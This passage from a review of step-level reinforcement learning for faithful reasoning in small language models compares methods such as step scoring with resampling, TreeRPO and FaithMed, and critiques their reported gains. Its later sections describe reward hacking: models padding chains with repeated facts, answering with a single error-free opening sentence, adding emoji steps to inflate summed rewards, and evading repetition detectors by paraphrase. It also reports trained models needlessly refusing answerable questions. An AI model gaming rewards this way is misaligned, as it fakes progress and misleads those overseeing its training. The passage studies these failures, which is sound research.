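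This is close to truncated resampling, but the training pair consists of two single steps. The shared prefix provides context and isn't trained on, so it can't be penalised twice. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends this by scoring every step with a process reward model, instead of training only on the first wrong one.

Lai and colleagues found that training a model on its own corrections worked better than training it on GPT-4's. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 54.8% on MATH before this training, 55.1% after training on GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% after training on its own. They argue that GPT-4's wording is so improbable for the smaller model that it is hard to make it more likely through training. Truncated resampling has the same advantage, since the small model writes its own second attempts. A 72-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 61.7% to 64.7% with the full method.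 Lai and colleagues didn't test any model below 7 billion parameters.

Step-DPO would never examine rollout A because its answer is right. It could also select a false step as the preferred one if a continuation reached the right answer through a mistake. Lai and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that GPT-4 or a person filter out such steps.

### Branching at every step

*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses no judge and branches at every step. The model writes eight versions of the first step, then eight continuations of each, then eight continuations of each of those. A step here is a block of up to 384 tokens and can end mid-sentence. A program checks the answer at the end of each branch, and the reward for an earlier step is the average reward of the steps that branch from it. Training compares each step only with the others that continue the same text.

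The method leaves out any such group whose rewards differ by 0.1 or less. If "Oak opened in 1950" and "Oak opened in 1911" were two such steps and both always led to "Elm", their rewards would be equal, so comparing them would give no reason to prefer the true date.

Yang and colleagues also change how GRPO scales its advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 get the same advantages (±1) as rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. They instead divide by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the group's average, so the first group gets only ±0.04. They say this keeps GRPO's original scale for right-or-wrong rewards, but μ(1 − μ) is the variance of such rewards, not their standard deviation, so the second group gets ±2 instead of ±1.

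On four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 2.9 percentage points more accurate on average than one trained with GRPO, and its responses were 18.1% shorter. Both models were trained for the same number of steps, but with different amounts of sampling. GRPO sampled eight responses per question, with at most 9,216 tokens in total. A full tree has 584 blocks and up to about 224,000 tokens, 24 times as many, though fewer are generated when branches finish early. Truncated resampling needs much less sampling than a full tree because it branches at most once per original rollout, at a point the judge has chosen.

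### How often does the second attempt help?

Nie and colleagues recorded what happened when their three models resampled during training.

| Model | Resampling triggered | Second version scored higher | Originals with a hallucination | Second versions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 17.27% | 83.24% | 88.30% | 61.20% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.46% | 72.45% | 74.25% | 59.06% |
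| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.98% | 65.94% | 65.14% | 34.60% |

The second version usually scored higher, but for the two weaker models it still contained a hallucination more than half the time. The judge had already passed the prefix, so these hallucinations are probably mostly in the new text. The explicit scores are therefore also needed to penalise hallucinated sentences in the second version.

Some of the improvement also comes from selection. The method resamples a chain because the judge found something wrong with it, so a second draw would tend to look better even if the model had learned nothing. This doesn't undermine the method, which only needs a better continuation to compare with the worse one, but the 83.24% isn't evidence that the model can correct itself. Nie and colleagues don't report the hallucination rate in fresh rollouts for the same questions, which would be a useful comparison.

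The trigger rates are hard to reconcile with the other columns. Any hallucination that the judge detects should trigger resampling. If 88.30% of all the DeepSeek student's original chains contained one, the trigger rate should be close to 88%, not 17%. If the 88.30% refers only to chains that triggered resampling, that figure should be 100%.

The difference could arise if HHEM-2.1 triggered the resampling and another model, such as Qwen3-32B, later checked the chains that had been cut. About 12% of the DeepSeek student's cuts and about 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's would then be false alarms by the second model's standard. This pattern is plausible because false alarms should make up a larger share of cuts for a model that hallucinates less. Alternatively, the trigger rate might be a share of sentences, not of rollouts. Nie and colleagues don't provide enough detail to decide between these explanations.

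The trigger rate determines whether most of the additional rollouts continue from a prefix or start fresh. If the rate is 17% per rollout, only about 1.4 of the eight additional rollouts for each question would continue from a prefix, and the other 6.6 would be fresh. If it is 88%, about seven would continue from a prefix.

Resampling also can't explain all of the token reduction that Nie and colleagues attribute to it. Their method used 67% fewer tokens per sample than ordinary GRPO for the DeepSeek student, and the reduction was even larger for the Qwen3 models. A reused prefix doesn't have to be generated again, but at most half of the 16 rollouts can reuse one, so reuse must save less than 50% of the tokens if the chains stay the same length. Most of the reduction must therefore come from shorter chains, which the penalties for repetition and redundancy also encourage.

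### Filling the sampling budget

Nie and colleagues used the DeepSeek student to compare three ways of using the remaining rollouts when the judge finds fewer than eight chains to cut. All three began with eight rollouts and resampled every chain in which the judge found a hallucination.

| Use of the remaining rollouts | Rollouts per question | Answer faithful rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 16 | 77.41 | 60.39 |
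| Cut existing chains at random sentences and continue | 16 | 76.59 | 60.52 |
| Answer again from scratch | 16 | 79.77 | 62.28 |

Nie and colleagues adopted answering from scratch because it worked best. It scored 2.4 points higher on faithfulness and 1.9 points higher on F1 than using no extra rollouts, while scores typically vary by about one point between runs. Most of the faithfulness gain came from Natural Questions, one of the five datasets, where the rate rose from 69.03% to 76.20%. On HotpotQA, faithfulness was half a point lower.

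Random cuts did no better than leaving the budget unused, even though they provided more training text, possibly because they repeat beginnings the model has already written, while a fresh rollout can take a different approach. Sullivan and Koller show that repeated beginnings also get extra weight in training.

The comparison doesn't show that the location of the cut matters, because all three versions included the judge's cuts. Removing resampling altogether lowered the faithful rate much more, to 67.19%, but that doesn't isolate the effect of location either. A direct test would replace each of the judge's cuts with a cut at a random sentence, while keeping the number of resampled and fresh rollouts the same. If the results were just as good, the benefit would come from continuing partial chains in general, not from returning to just before a hallucination.

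## How much did step-level training improve small models?

Step-level training helped the weakest small model far more than the stronger ones. When Nie and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student with step scores and resampling, its share of hallucinated sentences fell by about two-thirds, and its rate of faithful answers rose by 13.6 percentage points. Their two Qwen3 models already had much higher rates and gained only 1 to 2 points. Other groups also found that rewarding sound steps makes steps more faithful, mostly in larger models. All these results concern context faithfulness.

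### Answers on five datasets

Nie and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, then tested them on the same five datasets as the untrained models. Only HotpotQA supplied both training and test questions. GRPO, FSPO (Li and Ng's method) and Nie and colleagues' new method all used 16 rollouts per question. The other baselines were fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and Self-Refine, in which a model revises its answer up to three times without training.

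Each cell gives the answer faithful rate and then F1, averaged over the five datasets. The scores for the three reinforcement-learning methods are averages of five runs.

| Model | Untrained | Outcome-only GRPO | FSPO | Step scores and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 66.20 / 44.87 | 77.29 / 38.71 | 69.50 / 54.17 | 79.77 / 62.28 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.32 / 60.21 | 80.00 / 63.73 | 81.69 / 61.54 | 83.54 / 65.08 |
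| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.12 / 69.25 | 81.80 / 69.90 | 90.18 / 69.45 | 91.46 / 73.69 |

The new method has the best averages for every model. The paper reports that the method beats the best baseline by 7.29% for F1 and 1.73% for faithfulness, but these appear to be relative gains. The average lead is about 4.4 percentage points for F1 and 1.3 for faithfulness.

The lead in faithfulness also shrinks as the models get better. For Qwen3-1.7B, the new method is only 0.21 points ahead of the strongest baseline, distillation, which scores 91.25. The untrained models' faithful rates on each dataset are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test set. If so, the lead is about five answers out of 2,500. It is also smaller than the typical variation in scores between runs, which is 0.7 points.

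Qwen3-1.7B's improvement in F1 is more convincing, but about half of it comes from SQuAD, where F1 rose from 73.48 to 85.09. On TriviaQA, F1 fell slightly, from 78.48 to 77.69. F1 also depends on how closely a model's wording matches the reference answers. The DeepSeek student's F1 is 23.6 points higher with the new method than with GRPO, but its faithful rate is only 2.5 points higher, so much of the F1 difference may come from shorter or more conventional answers.

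The answer faithful rate is close to a measure of accuracy. The judge's instructions include a question about which of two magazines started first. The judge is told to mark a wrong choice "incorrect" because it contradicts the passage, and to mark "I don't know" as "not attempted". Probably only answers marked "correct" count as faithful, in which case a model can't raise its score by declining to answer.

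### Hallucinated sentences

Nie and colleagues also counted hallucinated sentences in NewsQA chains of thought before and after training. The key path consists of the sentences that most affect the answer's perplexity.

| Model and answer | All sentences | Key path only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student 1.5B, right answer | 21.03% → 7.52% | 19.28% → 5.04% |
| DeepSeek student 1.5B, wrong answer | 40.64% → 13.87% | 35.75% → 10.21% |
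| Qwen3-1.7B, right answer | 8.26% → 5.40% | 6.96% → 4.86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, wrong answer | 19.72% → 11.48% | 18.77% → 9.75% |

This is the best evidence that the method works as intended. The rates fell for both models, whether or not the answer was right, and the sentences that mattered most improved about as much as the rest. The judge here was Qwen3-32B, while HHEM-2.1 scored the steps during training, so the improvement also appears under a judge that wasn't used for training.

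The table compares the trained models only with the untrained ones, though. The paper doesn't report hallucination rates per sentence for GRPO or FSPO, so it is unclear from the table how much of the fall came from the step scores and how much would have happened with other training. The training curves for the DeepSeek student do include GRPO, and they show that the new method produced more chains with no hallucinated sentence. But GRPO's chains were much longer, and longer chains are more likely to contain at least one.

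The new method also did best on the follow-up questions that GPT-5.2 wrote to trigger the original models' mistakes. The answer faithful rate was 65.54% for the DeepSeek student, compared with 52.94% after GRPO, and 68.10% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 62.16% after GRPO.

Whether the new method's advantage over GRPO grows under attack depends on the measure and the model, although Nie and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek student's results that it does. That student's faithful rate is a relative 8.8% higher than with GRPO on ordinary NewsQA questions and 23.8% higher on the follow-up questions. But relative gains look bigger when the starting rate is low, and the new method reduces unfaithful answers by nearly the same proportion on both, 25% on ordinary questions and 27% on follow-ups. For Qwen3-1.7B, the relative advantage in faithful rate shrinks from 14.1% on ordinary questions to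 9.6% on follow-ups.

### Which part of the method helped?

Nie and colleagues retrained the DeepSeek student several times, removing one part of the training method each time. Removing resampling reduced faithfulness the most.

| Training | Answer faithful rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20 | 44.87 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 77.29 | 38.71 |
| Full method | 79.77 | 62.28 |
| Full method without resampling | 67.19 | 54.31 |

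Without resampling, the model was still trained with step scores and penalties for repetition and redundancy. Its F1 was well above the untrained model's, but its answers were hardly more faithful, and on NewsQA they were less faithful (58.92, compared with 67.40 for the untrained model). An outcome reward alone did 10 points better on average. The step scores may still have improved the model's reasoning, but the ablation covers only answers.

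Resampling had a surprisingly large effect. The version that added only resampled rollouts scored about 10 points higher than the version without resampling, yet it had only about 1.4 extra continuations per question, if the reported trigger rate is a share of rollouts. Either a few well-placed continuations help a lot, or the trigger rate measures something else.

The ablation also leaves out the most informative test, because no version keeps resampling but drops the step scores. Resampling with an outcome reward can't penalise a false step that leaves the answer unchanged, so such a version might produce equally faithful answers with worse reasoning. Without it, we can't tell how much the step scores contribute. (Removing the repetition or redundancy penalty lowered the faithful rate by 5.7 or 1.9 points.)

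Bad step scores can undo the benefit of training. When Qwen3-8B replaced HHEM-2.1 as the training judge, Qwen3-0.6B's faithful rate fell to 76.05, about 5 points below its rate before training. The DeepSeek student still improved to 76.40, perhaps because it had more obvious mistakes to correct.

### Were shorter chains responsible?

The new method produced far less text than GRPO during training. Average output was 337 tokens with the new method and 1,027 with GRPO for the DeepSeek student, 204 and 1,514 for Qwen3-0.6B, and 231 and 1,805 for Qwen3-1.7B.

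A model can lower its share of hallucinated sentences by leaving out claims it is likely to get wrong, though shorter chains don't automatically have a lower share. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of behaviour in final answers when a model received a reward of 1 if every sentence of its answer was supported and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but its average score for covering the information the question called for fell from 0.459 to 0.334. With the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, the average number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

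Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward for covering the required points. The reward for a right answer has a similar role in Nie and colleagues' method, and the rise in F1 shows that the models didn't simply stop answering. But Nie and colleagues' questions have short answers, and a model may be able to answer some without writing out the reasoning, so correct answers don't guarantee that the shorter chains still contain every necessary inference.

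The limit on response length may also have held back the GRPO baseline. Training cut off every response at 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1,805 tokens with GRPO, so fewer than a quarter of its outputs can have been shorter than 1,024 tokens, and many probably reached the limit. An output cut off before giving an answer earns the same reward as a wrong answer, however good its reasoning was. GRPO might have done better with a higher limit, or with the repetition penalty that only the new method had.

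If the same limit applied during testing, missing answers could also have lowered GRPO's scores directly, but they probably don't explain most of the difference. On SQuAD, GRPO reduced Qwen3-1.7B's faithful rate from 93.40 to 79.56 but raised its F1 from 73.48 to 76.90, and a missing answer would lower both. If missing answers accounted for the whole drop in faithfulness, about 15% of answers would be missing and the rest would need an average F1 of about 90, which is higher than the best F1 any method achieved on SQuAD (85.09).

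Shorter outputs also saved training time, but not for every model.

| Model | GPU hours, GRPO | GPU hours, step scores and resampling | Of which judge and similarity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 23.52 | 32.92 | 9.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.27 | 26.16 | 7.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.59 | 29.28 | 8.16 |

Nie and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek student trained more slowly because it wrote more redundant sentences. But the similarity checks that detect redundancy took only 0.4 hours longer for this model than for Qwen3-1.7B. A more likely reason is that GRPO's outputs were shorter for the DeepSeek student, so there was less text to cut.

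### Scoring the whole chain or each step

Pham and colleagues tested a simpler reward on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter judge, fine-tuned on GRACE, labelled each step as faithful or unfaithful. The reward for a rollout was the F1 score of its answer plus the share of faithful steps, minus a penalty for bad formatting. GRPO then gave every token in the rollout the same advantage, so the method didn't penalise unfaithful steps individually.

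The table gives the percentage of faithful steps according to Qwen3.5-27B.

| Model | Untrained | Reward for answer only | Reward for answer and faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the answer-only reward made the steps less faithful, and adding the step scores made them more faithful than they were originally. The effect was much smaller for the larger models. A second judge, Gemma-4-31B, ranked the three versions of each model in the same order. But the 4-billion-parameter model improved by only about 1 point over answer-only training, and without repeated runs, a difference that small could be due to chance.

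The judges aren't independent of the training either. The labels used to fine-tune the training judge came from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the same families as the judges that scored the results. If these models miss the same errors, training could exploit that, and the scores from both judges would improve even if the reasoning didn't. People labelled the GRACE test set but not the chains from this experiment.

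The step scores also improved accuracy slightly. For Qwen3-1.7B, F1 on the exam questions rose from 53.5 with the answer-only reward to 56.0 with both rewards, and on the Wikipedia questions it rose from 39.1 to 40.1. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model improved together for about 400 training steps, then the answer-only version levelled off while the other improved a little further. We would expect this if the step scores still distinguish between rollouts whose answers are equally good.

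*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also directly compared scoring whole chains with scoring individual steps. It trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions by searching for evidence over several turns. Each turn counted as one step and contained some reasoning and either a search or an answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored the turns on a 15-item checklist based on medical practice, with items such as whether the model assessed the evidence it found and applied it to the patient.

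One version of the training scored the whole chain with the checklist. The other compared each step with other steps taken in a similar situation and added the result, weighted by 0.05, to the advantage from the final answer. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
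| Outcome reward and whole-chain score | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Outcome reward and step scores | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Training with step scores raised accuracy by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger, while whole-chain scores added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that with a whole-chain score, an early search gets credit or blame for what the model does much later. Their diagnostic tests support this, since comparing similar steps helped little when the scores still came from the whole chain.

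The advantage was smaller when the models first trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1. Training with step scores then beat training with the outcome reward by only 1.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B. This matters because most small reasoning models have already learned from a larger model's reasoning chains, although usually not on this task.

The checklist scores improved too. Qwen3-1.7B's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 20.6 before training to 31.6 after training with whole-chain scores and 38.8 after training with step scores. But the models had trained on these checklist items, and a step can satisfy an item while also containing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to meet the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

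### Fewer hallucinated answers, more refusals

Gui and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are larger than the models at the centre of this research and were not trained as reasoning models. They trained the models on MuSiQue and tested them on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The supplied documents contained all the necessary evidence for some questions but only part of it for others, where the correct response was "I don't know". A hallucinated answer here means any wrong answer other than a refusal.

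Each cell gives the percentage of correct responses, then the percentage of hallucinated answers, both averaged over the three datasets. TruthRL is another reinforcement-learning method, whose reward is +1 for a correct response, −1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a needless refusal.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 30.4 | 67.8 / 16.2 |
| GRPO | 80.7 / 16.1 | 82.8 / 14.4 |
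| TruthRL | 81.2 / 13.1 | 82.2 / 9.3 |
| Gui and colleagues | 84.3 / 9.8 | 82.4 / 7.3 |

Step-level training reduced hallucinated answers by a reported 4.7 points and increased correct responses by 1.6 points, averaged across comparisons with GRPO and TruthRL. TruthRL is the fairer comparison because it also treats refusals differently from wrong answers. Against TruthRL alone, the reduction in hallucinated answers is about 2.7 points.

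The average also masks lower accuracy when the documents contained the evidence. On those questions, the Qwen model trained with their method answered 70.7% correctly, compared with 78.2% after GRPO. It hallucinated on 8.7% and needlessly refused about 21%, while the GRPO model hallucinated on 16.2% and needlessly refused about 6%. It made up for this on questions with missing evidence, where it correctly refused 94.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for GRPO. GRPO would be more accurate on an ordinary open-book test where every question has an answer.

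Most of the reduction in hallucinated answers came from changing the reward for answers and refusals rather than from adding step scores. For the Qwen model, replacing GRPO's reward with the new answer reward cut hallucinated answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, but also lowered correct responses from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding step scores to the new reward reduced hallucinated answers further, to 7.3%, and raised correct responses to 82.4%. Adding them to GRPO's original reward instead gave 77.8% correct responses and 12.0% hallucinated answers.

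The steps changed more. During training, the Qwen model's share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while it barely changed under GRPO and TruthRL. Gui and colleagues count a step as faithful only if it uses the required evidence, so a model can raise this share by dropping plans and restatements as well as by making fewer false claims. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the improvement. The 31-point rise therefore shows that the model learned what the judge rewards, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinated steps the model stopped writing.

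### Mathematics and common sense

Both groups found better results on math, even though they had trained their models on questions about text. Nie and colleagues tested the DeepSeek student on two sets of math problems and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | Step scores and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.80% | 71.80% | 75.20% | 78.40% |
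| GSM8K | 75.60% | 79.24% | 82.40% | 85.80% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.40% | 36.80% | 33.20% | 38.60% |

The gains were less clear on tests of factual accuracy. GRPO scored slightly higher than the new method on HaluEval (50.90% vs 50.10%), and distillation scored slightly higher than it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (41.14% vs 39.71%).

Nie and colleagues attribute the improvements to removing unfaithful statements from the reasoning, but shorter solutions could also explain them. If the math tests limited output length, a model that had learned to write concisely would finish more solutions, even if its individual steps were no better. Reporting how many solutions each model finished would help distinguish the two explanations.

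Gui and colleagues compared their method only with GRPO. The model trained with their method solved 86.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 72.3% for GRPO, and 53.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 46.6%. They don't give the untrained model's scores in this comparison, so their method may have improved the model's mathematics, or it may only have harmed it less than GRPO's training on Wikipedia questions did.

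The share of faithful steps was also higher on GSM8K (74.1% compared with 67.5%) and MATH-500 (52.3% compared with 45.2%). A judge scored each sentence against a reference solution, so a valid step from a different solution could count as unfaithful, and models that stay closer to the standard approach would score better. On MATH-500, the step-trained model wrote about 4 steps per problem, compared with about 6 for GRPO.

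### Has anyone repeated the results?

No independent replication of Nie and colleagues' training seems to have been published. The closest thing to a replication is of FSPO, which both groups ran as a baseline, with uneven results. In Nie and colleagues' tests, FSPO raised the DeepSeek student's F1 by 9.3 points but changed the Qwen3 models' scores by less than 1.5 points.

Gui and colleagues ran FSPO's official code on their two larger models. Correct responses rose from 62.3% to 73.0% for Llama but fell from 67.8% to 66.0% for Qwen. Nearly all of the difference came from questions with missing evidence, where Llama refused more often after training and Qwen less often. When the evidence was present, FSPO raised correct answers slightly for both models, from 56.2% to 57.3% for Llama and from 49.3% to 52.6% for Qwen.

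## How can a model collect step rewards without reasoning better?

A model can collect step rewards without reasoning better if it restates supported facts, adds irrelevant ones, writes almost nothing, or uses phrases that its judge scores too highly. These are forms of reward hacking, or raising a reward without doing what its designers wanted. Making step rewards depend on a correct answer prevents the worst cases, but a model can still pad its reasoning or leave most of it out.

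For questions about a passage, the concern is context faithfulness, but most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from mathematics.

### Two films and a lot of repetition

Nie and colleagues recorded an example while training the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student. The question was which film, *Wild City* or *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier. The model needed to find the two directors, look up their birth dates and compare them. It wrote hundreds of words about their careers and stated at least seven times that Henri Colpi directed *Codine*. It gave the birth dates only once, in a sentence that mistook the dates of Colpi's life for the years he was active, and it never compared them.

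Every supported sentence before a right answer earns +1, whether or not the answer depends on it. A model can safely earn this reward by repeating a fact that the judge has already accepted, while a new inference risks −1. A longer chain doesn't earn a bigger total, though, because the method doesn't add up rewards over a chain.

### What five repeats cost

To discourage padding, Nie and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that their meanings can be compared. They match each sentence in the chain to the most similar earlier one, called its anchor. A sentence counts as redundant if its similarity to its anchor is above 0.9 and the judge accepts it. The first redundant sentence with a given anchor loses 0.2 from its reward, the second loses 0.4, and so on, but the penalty can't take a reward below zero.

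Five repeats of one sentence therefore earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Whether training discourages them depends on the rest of the group, because a sentence's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Suppose one rollout has the right answer, three useful sentences and these five repeats, while each of the other seven rollouts has three sentences. The table leaves out the answer tokens and the separate penalty for repeated phrases, and assumes all sentences have the same length and none is hallucinated.

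| Repeat | Reward | Advantage if all eight answers are right | Advantage if the other seven are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | −0.10 | +1.35 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.30 | +1.15 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.50 | +0.95 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | −0.70 | +0.75 |
| Fifth | 0 | −0.90 | +0.55 |

The penalty works on the easy question, but on the hard one training reinforces even the fifth repeat, because its reward of zero is higher than the −1 given to every sentence in the wrong rollouts.

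The calculation also assumes that all five repeats have the same anchor. If each repeat is a paraphrase that most resembles the one just before it, each has a new anchor and loses only 0.2. The model could then earn 0.8 for every paraphrase, however many it wrote.

Nie and colleagues compared this penalty with a simpler one that subtracts 0.2 for every similar earlier sentence. Five copies of a sentence lose the same amount of reward under both, but the simpler penalty can penalise long chains heavily. Suppose a chain gives the opening years of six bridges in sentences that differ only in the name and the year. If the embedding model rates them all as similar, the sixth sentence loses its whole reward because it resembles the five before it, even though it states a new fact.

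The simpler version gave a larger penalty than the anchor version in 20.54% of chains with a redundancy penalty, and in 71.14% of those longer than 500 tokens. It is therefore harsher on long chains, but these figures don't measure how many of the sentences it penalised were useful. On NewsQA, the anchor version had an answer faithful rate of 80.84, compared with 79.96 for the simpler one, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

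### Repeated phrases

A second penalty depends on the share of short phrases in a chain that repeat earlier ones word for word. If the share is above a threshold, every supported sentence in a rollout with a right answer loses some reward. With two-word phrases, for example, writing "The Elm Bridge opened in 1904" twice gives 11 phrases, and 5 of them (45%) are repeats. If the second sentence is instead "In 1904 the Elm Bridge was opened", the share falls to 25%. This penalty therefore detects a model stuck in a loop more easily than one that paraphrases.

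Removing the repetition penalty lowered the DeepSeek student's average answer faithful rate by 5.7 points and its F1 by 7.6. Removing the redundancy penalty lowered them by 1.9 and 1.2 points.

Nie and colleagues argue that the redundancy penalty matters most for complex reasoning, citing a 4.5-point drop on TriviaQA when they removed it. But on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, removing it lowered faithfulness by only 1.5 points and raised F1 slightly. The penalty's effect also depends on its settings. Replacing 0.2 with two other values gave average faithful rates of 76.81 and 75.30, both lower than the 77.88 without the penalty.

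These results measure answers, so they don't show how much padding the penalties removed. During training, the embedding model detected redundancy at rates of 15.51% for the DeepSeek student, 11.06% for Qwen3-0.6B and 9.84% for Qwen3-1.7B. Nie and colleagues treat these as rates of reward hacking, but they don't report how often the models repeated themselves before training.

Other work supports penalising repetition, though a detector can miss some cases. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) found that a repetition penalty made reinforcement learning more stable for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed within five updates after long, repetitive responses with correct answers began to appear. Giving such responses a reward of zero didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

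### Irrelevant facts and refusals

In the film example, the model also mentions that Ringo Lam, the director of *Wild City*, made films with Jean-Claude Van Damme. The first time it says so, the sentence is supported and new, so neither the judge nor the redundancy penalty counts against it. Gui and colleagues criticise factual-accuracy rewards for allowing sentences like this. Their stricter rule would reject it, because the only evidence required is who directed each film and when each director was born. Their judge also rejects restatements, so it covers padding.

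Refusing to answer is another way to avoid false claims. Some earlier methods find questions a model keeps getting wrong and train it to refuse them. Gui and colleagues object that the model's abilities change during training, so it may learn to refuse questions it could later have answered. Their reward scores a right answer higher than a needless refusal. Even so, their Qwen model refused answerable questions more often than the GRPO version did.

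Nie and colleagues' reward treats a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model can't gain from refusing. But it would also penalise an honest refusal if the passage didn't contain the answer.

### Writing almost nothing

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems using only scores from a process reward model. One of the reward models they used, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, checks for wrong steps, and they took its lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. Within 100 training steps, the model was answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," and its accuracy had fallen to 0%. The sentence received the maximum reward of 1.0 because it contains no mistake.

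Cheng and colleagues' models learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Their judge reads from left to right, so its score for a sentence can't take into account that no solution follows. *PRPO* (2026) suggests another reason training on step scores alone can shorten responses. A model reaches a later step only by writing everything before it, so updates that make the earlier text less likely also make the model less likely to reach the later step.

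Step rewards may not always be the cause of the problem. In *ExpRL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with step rewards and a length penalty stopped dividing most of its responses into steps. This didn't happen in a run without the penalty, and the paper concludes that the penalty was the main cause. But that run used a different version of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

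Requiring a right answer prevents empty responses. But under Nie and colleagues' method, one supported sentence followed by a right answer still earns full reward, even if the sentence doesn't lead to the answer. This may partly explain why their trained models wrote such short chains.

### Phrases that the judge overrates

When Tiwari and colleagues used a different judge, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

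The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the gain came from style. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Accuracy barely changed, so the rest of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either. AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would earn more reward without reasoning better on problems it could learn to solve.

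The researchers also searched for text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. Adding 100 tokens, typically including connecting words like "Therefore", raised the small Skywork judge's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377.

Nie and colleagues didn't run tests like these on HHEM-2.1, but their models also improved under a second judge, which suggests that the models weren't only exploiting HHEM-2.1's mistakes.

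### The case against process reward models

Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models while developing R1 and counted them among its unsuccessful attempts. According to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-AI's reasons were that reasoning is hard to divide into steps and that the reward models generalise poorly, invite reward hacking and make training inefficient.

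Li and colleagues add that a fixed judge doesn't adapt as the model's writing changes during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra reward term gives a model something new to exploit. For example, a model can reduce its redundancy penalty by paraphrasing the steps it repeats.

Pan and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a structural problem because reward models receive only the text and can't verify the reasoning behind it. Their argument is weaker for context faithfulness, because a judge only has to compare the text with the passage.

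### Changing how step scores add up

Adding up step scores causes some of the worst failures. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with a reward for right answers plus the sum of its step scores. The model learned to write many trivial steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, an emoji scored 0.20 and every extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42. The model was less accurate than one rewarded only for right answers. Combining step and answer rewards is therefore not enough to prevent this failure if a model can raise the step total without limit.

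Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and the emoji earns −0.7, so extra steps can't raise the total. The second gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. Most terms cancel in the sum, which limits the total. Both made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

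If a step's value is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, training reinforces a good opening even when the solution fails. Cheng and colleagues found that this led models to write openings without solving the problem. They instead set a step's value to the lowest score from that step onwards. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the first has a value of 1.2 under the sum but −0.5 under the minimum.

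Training collapsed at training step 25 when the step rewards were summed, but when the minimum step reward was used instead, reward hacking appeared only at about training step 270. Li and colleagues object that the minimum can give too much weight to a detour in otherwise sound reasoning.

### Adding a reward for right answers

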